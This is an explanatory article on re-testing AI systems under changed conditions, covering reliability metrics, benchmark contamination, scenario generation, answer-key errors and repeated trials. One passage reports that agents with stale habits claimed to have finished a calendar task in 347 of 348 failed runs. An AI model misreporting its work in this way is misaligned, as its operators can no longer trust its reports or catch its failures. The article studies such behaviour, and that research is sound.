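# Testing whether AI systems keep their capabilities under new conditions

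## Capability, reliability and the conditions of a test

Graded re-testing tests whether an AI system that does a task well in one setting still does it well in another. A system's original conditions are the tasks, inputs, tools and surroundings for which its developers built and tuned it. Its users then phrase their requests differently, connect it to other software or change the rules it has to apply. If nobody tuned the system for such a change, it is working under novel conditions, and its old score is only indirect evidence of how well it will do. Evaluators therefore test it again on scenarios they write themselves, which neither the system nor its developers have seen. They run each scenario several times, compare the success rate with a threshold they set in advance, and repeat the test after a failure, a repair or an update.

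An online shop, for example, uses an AI agent (a language model that can call software tools and act on what they return) to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order in the shop's database, applies the refund policy, and pays or declines the refund. It handles 98% of requests correctly. The shop then moves to a new database, in which some fields have new names, and cuts the return period from 30 days to 14. The owner wants the agent to handle at least 95% of requests correctly under the new conditions, but cannot tell from the 98% figure whether it will, because the shop measured that figure with the old database and policy.

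Much of the procedure comes from reliability engineering, the study of how dependably machines and other systems work over time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies its principles to AI. A claim that a system is reliable needs a definition of failure, which depends on what the system is supposed to do. It also needs an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers, and documented evidence, which holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. When a prompt, policy, model or tool changes, Pan and colleagues say the operator should record the change and retest the affected parts. By that standard, the shop has good evidence, but only for the conditions it operated under before the change.

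The practice of holding data back comes from machine learning. A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers set some examples aside and score the model on those. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a public set of 2,700 expert-level questions, has a private companion set for this reason. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably overfitted to the public set. A held-out scenario uses the same idea. However, ordinary held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good score on them mainly supports the claim that the model will do well on more data from that source. The refund agent, for example, could do very well on a thousand unseen requests from last year and still fail with the new database.

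### Three questions behind one score

Capability is whether the system can do the task at all. One success in several attempts is enough to show it, so evaluators use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds at tasks it can do, and its measure is pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed. Retention is how performance under new conditions compares with performance under the original ones.

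An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every kind of request or always on one kind. The refund agent's 98% could mean that it fails about one time in fifty on any request. It could also mean that it always fails on orders paid partly with a gift card, which make up 2% of the shop's business. The owner could then send gift-card orders to a person and trust the agent with the rest, but no such rule would help if the failures could occur on any order.

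Current models can be much more capable than they are reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and reached 100% when allowed four tries. When they had to be right on every try and on every close variant of a question, their average was 85.8%. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), so the 85.8% figure reflects both plain repetition and small changes of condition. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once, so failures are more common there than among easy questions in general.

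Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found a similar gap in agents that browse the web, handle files and serve customers. They ran each task five times with 15 models released over 24 months. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under identical conditions, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their definition of reliability also includes robustness to changed conditions and whether an agent's confidence matches its success. Some of the customer-service tasks involved refunds, and the agents' most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

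In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that for unattended work with high stakes, the average would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before consistency stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that, though they call their findings tentative. A refund is not high stakes in their sense. Still, at 98%, a shop with a thousand requests a week gets about twenty of them wrong, and whether the owner can accept that depends a good deal on which requests those are.

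### What can change

Rewording a request doesn't change the task. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription". They found that most models coped well with technical problems, such as a tool timing out or returning its data in another format, but that models varied a lot in how sensitive they were to paraphrase.

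A change of content keeps the same kind of task but uses new subject matter. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to work out a scientific law from four simulated observations. The models succeeded 58.6% of the time on classical laws and 21.3% of the time on laws from papers published after their training data ended. To succeed, an answer had to match the true formula exactly and predict the right numbers. Some of the gap may arise because the new laws are harder, not only because they are less familiar.

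Changes to an agent's tools and surroundings can be very small and still cause it to fail. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar service and renamed one field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had scheduled an event before the change kept writing "attendees", although the tool's current definition listed "guests". The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with nobody invited. Across several such changes, agents new to the task succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, while agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26% to 49%, even though they could find complete documentation with a single search. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported that the job was done. Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded every time, so the failures came from old habits rather than a lack of ability. A refund agent that keeps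 notes on past cases could carry the same kind of habit into the new database.

Some tool changes are superficial and leave the correct action as it was. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) covers stale examples in a tool's description, new parameter names and the addition of look-alike tools. Other changes alter what a value means. Xu and colleagues also reversed a priority scale, so that 1 went from highest to lowest while the tool's definition stayed the same.

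Changing the rules of a task can change the right answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives a case about suspected abuse of a referral scheme. The finding "no violation" has four points, and "misleading ad copy", which calls for closing the account, has three. Under the original rule, the finding with the most points decides the outcome, so the company does nothing. Under an amended rule, a finding that calls for closure takes priority, so the company closes the account on the same facts. An agent that repeats its old answer is now wrong, although that answer would still be right if only the wording had changed.

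A new rule seems to hurt a model's performance less when the model is told what the rule is. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) described a football shootout with changed rules, such as misses scoring points or the lowest total winning, and asked models who had won. Models trained to reason step by step were right 100% of the time, and older models without that training were right around 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, altered the classical laws without telling the models, which had to work out the changes from the four observations. No model recovered a single altered law exactly. The altered formulas were often more complicated as well, so familiarity with the old laws may not explain all of the failure. The puzzle-game study *Witness* (2026) isolates the effect better because it compared giving a model the rules with giving it general advice of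 the same length. The model Opus-5 scored 97.8 with the rules, 34.1 points higher than with the advice. A weaker model gained only about one point and stayed near 10, which suggests that stating the rules doesn't help a system that cannot apply them.

The refund agent faces new tools and new rules at the same time. The shop can at least write the new policy into the agent's instructions. *PolicyBank* (2026) addresses cases where a policy changes after deployment and the agent has to follow the new version before anyone rebuilds the system.

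### Two senses of "graded"

A test can be graded like an exam, by comparing the result with a pass threshold. This is the pass rate that a system must be shown to reach, and it is set before the test. The shop owner's 95% is a pass threshold. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) sets out a routine of this kind for companies whose supplier updates the underlying model. The company runs each test item several times and compares the results for each category of risk with limits it has already set. If the results fall outside those limits, the company reviews the update before adopting it.

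A test can also change conditions in increasing steps. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave seven models the same tool-using tasks undisturbed and then with light, medium and heavy disturbance. Light disturbance might give a tool a new but readable name, while heavier disturbance might replace the name with an opaque internal code. Other disturbances garbled the request or the data that came back. Average success fell from 97.9% on the undisturbed tasks to 86.9% under light disturbance, 72.4% under medium and 49.1% under heavy. The three models with perfect scores on the undisturbed tasks scored between 51% and 58% under heavy disturbance. Not all of the fall reflects lost ability, because one type of disturbance removed evidence from a tool's reply, and a human checker could recover even part of the answer in only 7 of 20 heavy cases of this type.

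Zheng and colleagues also tested disturbances in combination. At medium strength, success on the combinations averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the harder of the two disturbances alone. The refund agent could therefore do well with the new database and the old policy, and with the new policy and the old database, but still fail when both change.

### Pass rates and wrong verdicts

A trial is one run of the system on one scenario, which the evaluator scores as a success or a failure. The observed pass rate is the share of trials that succeed. The true pass rate is the share that would succeed over an unlimited number of trials under the same conditions, so it cannot be observed directly. The two rates will differ somewhat by chance, and this difference is called sampling error.

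Suppose the owner runs 20 new refund requests through the agent and it gets 19 right. The observed pass rate is 95%, which is what the owner asked for. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain that figure is. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true pass rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 19 successes in 20, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a range of about 76% to 99%, so the agent may be as good as it ever was, or it may be getting nearly a quarter of requests wrong. Scale AI uses such intervals in its rankings, and counts one model as better than another only if the bottom of the first model's interval is above the top of the second's.

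The owner still has to decide, and may make a false pass, where a system whose true pass rate is below the threshold passes the test, or a false fail, where a system above the threshold fails it. Suppose the agent needs at least 19 successes out of 20 to pass, and its true pass rate has dropped to 90%. The chance of 20 successes is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%, and the chance of exactly 19 is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or 27.0%, so the chance of a false pass is about 39%. The same rule fails the agent about 6% of the time if its true rate is still 98%, and about 19% of the time if it is 96%, which is still good enough for the owner.

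More trials help, but not equally for both agents. With 100 trials and 95 successes required, the 90% agent passes only about 6% of the time, but the 96% agent still fails about 21% of the time because its success rate is so close to the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the requests are a fair sample of those the agent will meet. If the owner tested twenty rewordings of one easy request, the pass rate would look respectable but the owner would learn almost nothing about how the agent handles the 14-day limit.

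## Making scenarios the system has not seen

The shop owner needs refund requests that are new to the agent, and some must involve the new database and the 14-day limit. The owner can reword old requests, collect new ones the same way as before, use requests that arrived after the agent's training ended, ask experienced staff to write some in private, or have a program generate them. These methods differ in cost and in how new the resulting requests are. A reworded request describes an old case in new words, but a request made 20 days after purchase now requires a different answer from the one the agent used to give.

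### How test questions get into training data

Writing new scenarios is harder than using a public benchmark, but the model may already have trained on the benchmark. Researchers call this contamination. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists three ways this happens: web pages quote the questions, developers build artificial training data from benchmark problems, and public datasets include the test portion of a benchmark along with the rest.

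Developers can search their training data for copies of test questions before they train a model. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. The K2-Horizon team searched its training data for runs of eight that also appeared in any of 18 benchmarks, and deleted every document that contained one. It found few matches, but this method misses questions that someone has paraphrased or translated. *IronLLM* (2026), which covers small models for robots and other devices, adds a comparison of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), which can catch reworded copies. Someone then has to decide which similar questions are copies and which merely cover the same topic.

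An outside evaluator usually can't see the training data and has to look for signs in the model's answers that it has seen the test questions before. One test hides an option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. If the model succeeds when the rest of the question gives no clue, it has probably seen the question before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option correctly much less often in newly generated questions than in existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove contamination. Evaluators can also compare models whose training ended at different times, as *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*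 (2026) does with questions about companies' annual reports.

Detecting contamination doesn't correct the score. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test set private because contamination cannot be undone. In an experiment in *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then answered them all correctly and ranked above GPT-4o-mini, which scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini 81%.

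### Changing existing questions

The easiest way to get a new question is to alter an old one with a known answer. The owner could turn a past request into a template with blanks for the product, price and purchase date, then fill it in a hundred different ways.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. It took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, and turned them into templates. Each template was filled 50 times with new names and numbers, which made 50 versions of the same 100-problem test. Of the 25 models tested, Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the original problems to 79.1% on the new versions, and Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 versions, by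 more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, although every version needed the same reasoning steps.

A further version of the problems included a remark that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. One problem is to work out how many kiwis a boy has picked, and the added remark is that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. The best model on this version, o1-preview, scored 77.4%, compared with 96% on the original problems.

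Mirzadeh and colleagues took their results as a sign that language models match patterns from their training data and do not really reason. The evidence from new names and numbers has since turned out to be weak. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that does not treat 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent problems. The change in score was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which alone could account for four of those eight cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping the numbers close to the original range. They also acknowledged that their results would not be significant under a different test recommended by other researchers.

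Some newer models still score lower when evaluators alter a question. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on predicting the output of 684 short programs, first with the inputs from a public benchmark and then with ten altered inputs for each program. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on the original inputs, but it got all ten altered inputs right for only 56% of the programs. Part of that fall comes from requiring all ten answers to be right. A model with 94% accuracy on each altered input, and independent errors, would meet that requirement for about 54% of programs. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much less. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which alters the wording of benchmark questions, GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting had the largest falls despite a high starting score. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models did when the test changed individual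 words or added context, but very little when it only padded the prompt.

Agents show the same unevenness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) gave ten leading models 25 tasks from each of its benchmarks, then the same tasks with one thing changed at a time. Some models with identical scores on the unchanged tasks degraded by very different amounts. A model's robustness also varied between benchmarks. Kimi-K3 held up best on one but ranked only in the middle on another.

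The main weakness of templates is that they only produce variations on cases somebody has already thought of. They can also produce too few cases affected by the change. Suppose the owner's template picks a purchase date at random from the past year. The old and new policies differ only for purchases made 15 to 30 days ago, which covers 16 of the 365 possible dates. An agent that still applied the 30-day limit would get almost 96% of these requests right and pass the owner's 95% threshold. The owner should therefore include plenty of dates from that range and report their results separately, since they are not a fair sample of the shop's ordinary requests.

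### Repeating the original recipe

A more expensive method is to make a second test set by following the instructions for the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image-recognition models. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same period. As in the original project, they paid online workers to pick out the images that showed a given object. Every model they tested did worse on the 10,000 new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

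A natural explanation is that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test. To check this, Recht and colleagues split the gap into three parts. Let A be a model's accuracy, S the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the much larger bodies of images from which the two sets are samples. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is what the model gained from tuning to the old test. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. The third is sampling error, which is about one point at most with 10,000 images. The results pointed to difficulty as the cause of the drop, because the order of the models hardly changed and each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost more, because they had been tuned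 to the old test more.

The difficulty depended on how many of the workers had to pick an image before it could go into the set. When Recht and colleagues matched the level of agreement in the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. When they used only the images that workers had picked most often, it was 2.1 points above. The labels were correct in both cases. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that the levels of agreement had not been matched accurately. Recht and colleagues had estimated agreement from a small number of workers per image, and choosing images by such a noisy estimate lets in some on which people agree less than the estimate suggests. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues found that a slightly harder test explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop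 that had looked like a failure to generalise.

### Telling unfamiliar from harder

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care to match difficulty. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K.

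"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checked in three ways that its new problems matched the old ones in GSM8K. People who were shown four old problems and one new one, and offered a reward for spotting the new one, succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People asked to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data all date from before GSM8K came out in 2021, did about equally well on the two sets.

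With those controls in place, a lower score on GSM1k is fairly good evidence of contamination. Scores fell by up to 8%, and almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new set. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K also tended to lose more, as expected if they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. The developers may also have cleaned their training data better, but they doubt that this is the main reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the contaminated models had learned something, since Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

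With a model that hasn't seen the old set, an evaluator can also estimate how many points memorisation adds to a score. In the CoEval experiment, the small model scored about 10 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones before it was trained to memorise the public set, which suggests that the public questions were easier. After that training, the gap was 26 points, so about 16 points can be attributed to memorisation. The 10-point gap may also include some memorisation, since the questions were already public when the base model was trained.

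The owner could compare the agent with an experienced clerk. Suppose the agent gets 98% of the old requests right and 93% of the new ones, while the clerk gets 99% and 95%. Then four of the five percentage points the agent lost probably reflect harder requests. However, in a smaller study on another image benchmark, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old images and on the new images that models found hardest. A set can therefore be harder for a model but not for a person, and the owner could not detect this from human results.

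Repeating the same method produces only more questions of the same kind. The owner could use them to find out whether the agent had memorised last year's requests, but not how it copes with the new database.

### Recent material and private questions

Material created after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, and it is often easy to collect. Zhao and colleagues relied on this when they drew scientific laws from recent papers. The method works only if the evaluator knows when training ended, and a recent text may repeat something much older. The protection is also temporary because the next model may train on this year's papers. The owner could use this month's refund requests without worrying that the model had seen them, but most will probably resemble last month's.

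Experts can write scenarios for exactly the cases that matter, such as a customer who returns two items bought on different days, but this costs more. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a question set of the same name, for which nearly 1,000 specialists competed for $500,000 in prizes, or about $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions in the later version. The organisers also removed questions that a model with a search engine could answer from an easily found web page. Such questions don't test reasoning, even if they are absent from the training data.

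When Scale AI launched its public ranking of models on the exam, it gave no scores on the private companion set, so outsiders could not yet check for overfitting. In general, outsiders cannot check the questions in a private test or repeat it. Zhang and colleagues compromised by promising to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95% on it.

A private question also becomes less private after its first use, because an evaluator has to send it to the developer's servers to test a model that runs there. Zhang and colleagues thought that developers would probably not train on the questions, but held back a few unused problems in case they did. Repeated use also makes a hidden set less useful in other ways.

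### Scenarios made by program

A template varies one request, but a program can also generate the data the request depends on. For the refund agent, it could invent customers and orders, write them into a test copy of the new database, and work out each correct decision by applying the 14-day rule. After each run, it would check whether the agent had paid the right amount to the right customer. Writing such a program takes time, but each further scenario then takes very little work. The program can also produce combinations that are rare in the shop's history, such as a late return of an order paid partly with a gift card. However, if the program counts the 14 days from the wrong date, its answers for requests near the limit will all be wrong in the same way. Invented customers may also write more clearly than real ones.

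AI agents can now do much of the work of building a benchmark. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents turn a short description of what to test into a finished benchmark. The agents search for existing datasets, design questions around the material, write the answers and review the results. Xiong and colleagues used the system to make 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each, with images, sound and text. Human reviewers judged 96% to 100% of the questions in each benchmark correct. GPT-6.1-Sol, which had built the questions, helped them, so they may have missed mistakes that this model cannot recognise.

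Models scored lower on the new benchmarks than on the ones that supplied the material. Xiong and colleagues set out to make harder questions, so the lower scores aren't evidence that the models had memorised the old ones. Their system can also analyse a model's mistakes and write new questions around them. These questions help find weak points, but scores on them aren't directly comparable with old scores, because the system has selected the questions for difficulty. The underlying pictures and recordings may also have been in the training data, even though the questions were not.

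### Checking the scenarios and their answers

Whoever writes a scenario also has to write down the correct result, and mistakes are common. Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each problem without seeing the intended answer, and discarded it if the two answers differed. Although the problems were school arithmetic, only 1,419 of 2,108 passed this check.

Altered questions need their own checks because a change in wording can change the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues confirmed that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers. They also read ten random examples from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used a language model to check that most altered versions of the GSM-Symbolic problems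 kept their meaning. Golsefid also measured how much each text had changed, because a generator prompted for a heavy rewrite may produce a light one. The four models in the study were already old when it appeared. The stronger ones handled rewording and typing errors well, but all four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. When a question rested on an impossible premise, they usually calculated an answer anyway.

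Checking is harder where few people know the answer. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later compared the biology and chemistry questions with the published literature and concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers also reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count. For the whole public set, they estimated 15.4%. Some of these disputes are about which answer is best, and in several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper that settled the matter. The true error rate is uncertain, but it is clearly too high for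 a test that requires a score of 95%.

The organisers' selection method probably made this worse. They accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the rest. Then 194 sound questions pass the filter, along with nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, and the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to about 13%.

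Tests of agents have the same problem, because their scoring often depends on hidden checks of what the agent did. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software, and automatic tests check whether the repairs work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. One task's description covers a single bug, but its tests also require fixes for two others. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, reviewers found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. If each of those faults had made correct behaviour count as a failure, a perfect agent would have scored 52%.

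Much smaller error rates can still change a test's conclusion. Suppose the shop owner writes 100 scenarios and gets four of the answers wrong, which is the error rate in the worst of the benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues built. Even if the agent answered all 100 correctly, it would score only 96%, compared with 98% under the old conditions. The owner would probably conclude that the move to the new database had lowered the agent's score by two points.

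An agent that is right 98% of the time scores even lower. Its answer and the key are both right in 0.98 × 0.96 = 94.1% of cases. If every decision is either to pay or to decline, the agent also scores a success when both are wrong, which adds 0.02 × 0.04, or less than 0.1 percentage points. Its expected score is about 94.2%, just under the owner's threshold of 95%, even though the agent has not got worse.

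Errors in the answer key can also help a bad agent. If the owner copies some answers from last year's records, a request made 20 days after purchase may still have "pay" as its correct answer. An agent would then get credit for ignoring the new 14-day policy and lose it for following the policy. Two people should therefore work out each answer independently, using the written policy. If the owner rechecks the scoring after the test, the check has to include some successes as well as failures, since correcting only the failures can only raise the score.

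## Repeating each test and scoring the repeats

Once the shop owner has a set of refund requests with a checked answer for each, the next step is to run every request through the agent several times. One run per request gives an average, but it doesn't show whether the agent would get the same result on a given request if it ran again.

### Why the same request can end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same request always gets the same reply.

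In practice, the same prompt can still produce different replies. Computers round off the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on that choice. Agents also vary for other reasons. For instance, a tool may time out on one run and respond on the next.

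Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs, using three open models on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They combined each model with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation, and sometimes increased it. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, also did much worse at zero, solving 20.4% of the tasks compared with 31.4% at its usual temperature. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then went on to different solutions.

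Bjarnason and colleagues point out that a gain of two or three points from a single run may be due to chance. The shop owner should test the agent at the sampling temperature it will use in the shop, because a lower temperature would not make the test repeatable and might change the result.

### At least once, or every time

Suppose the owner runs one request n times and the agent succeeds c times. The owner can use these results to estimate both pass@k (at least one success in k trials) and pass^k (success in all k). Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Then the estimates are

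pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The first formula is one minus the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial failed. The second is the share in which every trial succeeded. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the ordinary pass rate.

If the agent gets a request right in 8 of 10 trials, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four trials contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Since there were only two failures, every group of four contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

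Simply raising the observed rate to the fourth power, which turns 80% into 41%, overestimates pass^4 on average. Suppose the agent gets a request right half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 25%. In two trials it succeeds twice with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and never with probability 1/4. Squaring the observed rate gives 1, 1/4 and 0 in these cases, which averages to 37.5%. The formula gives 1, 0 and 0, which averages to the correct 25%.

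The formula needs at least k trials. With exactly k, each task scores either 1 or 0, and a single unlucky failure makes it 0. Running more trials makes the estimate steadier.

### Two agents with the same average

Two hypothetical refund agents both get 80% of requests right. The first has an 80% chance of success on every request. The second always succeeds on 80% of the requests and always fails on the rest. For the first agent, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. For the second, both scores are 80%, because running a request again never changes the result.

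Raising each agent's average success rate to the fourth power gives 41% for both, which is wrong by a factor of two for the second agent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives this shortcut for a single task, where it is correct if the trials are independent. Over a set of tasks it fails even with independent trials, because tasks differ in difficulty. The average of the fourth powers of the tasks' success rates is always at least as large as the fourth power of their average, and the two are equal only if every task has the same success rate. The 41% is the chance that four different requests, picked at random, all succeed.

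The table shows how large the error can be in practice by comparing the figures Bjarnason and colleagues measured for two of their agents with those the shortcut would give.

| Agent | Average | pass@5, measured | pass@5, shortcut | pass^5, measured | pass^5, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

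The shortcut makes both agents look far less consistent than they are and retrying look far more useful than it is. Devstral-2 failed about a quarter of the tasks in all five trials. Some of those failures may come from faulty tests in the benchmark, which retrying can't fix.

Trials can also affect one another. If the owner doesn't reset the test database, the refund paid in the first trial will still be recorded there when the second begins. An agent that keeps notes may copy its earlier answer, right or wrong. The owner should therefore restore the database and clear the notes before every trial.

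An evaluator can compute an average and also sort tasks into those the agent solved every time, sometimes or never, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. The shop could send the "never" requests to a person and look into the "sometimes" ones. The "every time" group shrinks as the number of trials grows, though. If the agent gets a request right 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of succeeding in all of five trials, but only a 12% chance in all of twenty.

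### Scoring consistency apart from success

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that did not depend on how often the agent succeeds. For each task, they take the observed success rate p and compute (2p − 1)², then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a single trial, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

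The first of the two 80% agents scores 0.6², or 0.36, and the second scores 1. An agent that failed every request would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate. It also doesn't cover how the agent reached its result, which Rabanser and colleagues score separately by comparing the actions and costs of different runs.

With few trials the score comes out too high. Suppose an agent in effect tosses a coin on every request, so its true score is 0. In five trials it gets all right or all wrong with probability 2/32, which scores 1. It gets one or four right with probability 10/32, which scores 0.36, and two or three right with probability 20/32, which scores 0.04. The average is

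(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues used five trials per task, so pure chance would produce a score of 0.2 in their setting. With K trials per task, the expected score is the true score plus 1/K of its distance from 1. An evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the observed score by K, subtracting 1, and dividing by K − 1. The first 80% agent would average 0.488 in five trials, and the correction brings it back to 0.36. Scores from tests with different numbers of trials aren't comparable without this correction.

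### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, combines repeats of a question with close variants of it. Kelly and colleagues began with 500 trial prompts from social media posts about AI mistakes, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning tests. They used these to identify 23 separate skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each of which had to test only one skill. Each seed also had to pass a review, which required that it be easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

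The last condition was that at least one of five models had to get the seed wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The selection took place in May and June 2026, and 321 seeds met the conditions. The finished exam covers 20 of the skills and has 136 families, each with a seed and three variants that share the same underlying logic. Of these families, 79 include images and 57 are text only, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

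The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each. A single wrong answer among the 16 fails the family. Faisal reports that each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. If the standard formula is applied to six answers, a prompt with one mistake scores C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or one third, so a model that made one mistake in its 24 answers to a family would get only a third of the credit for it.

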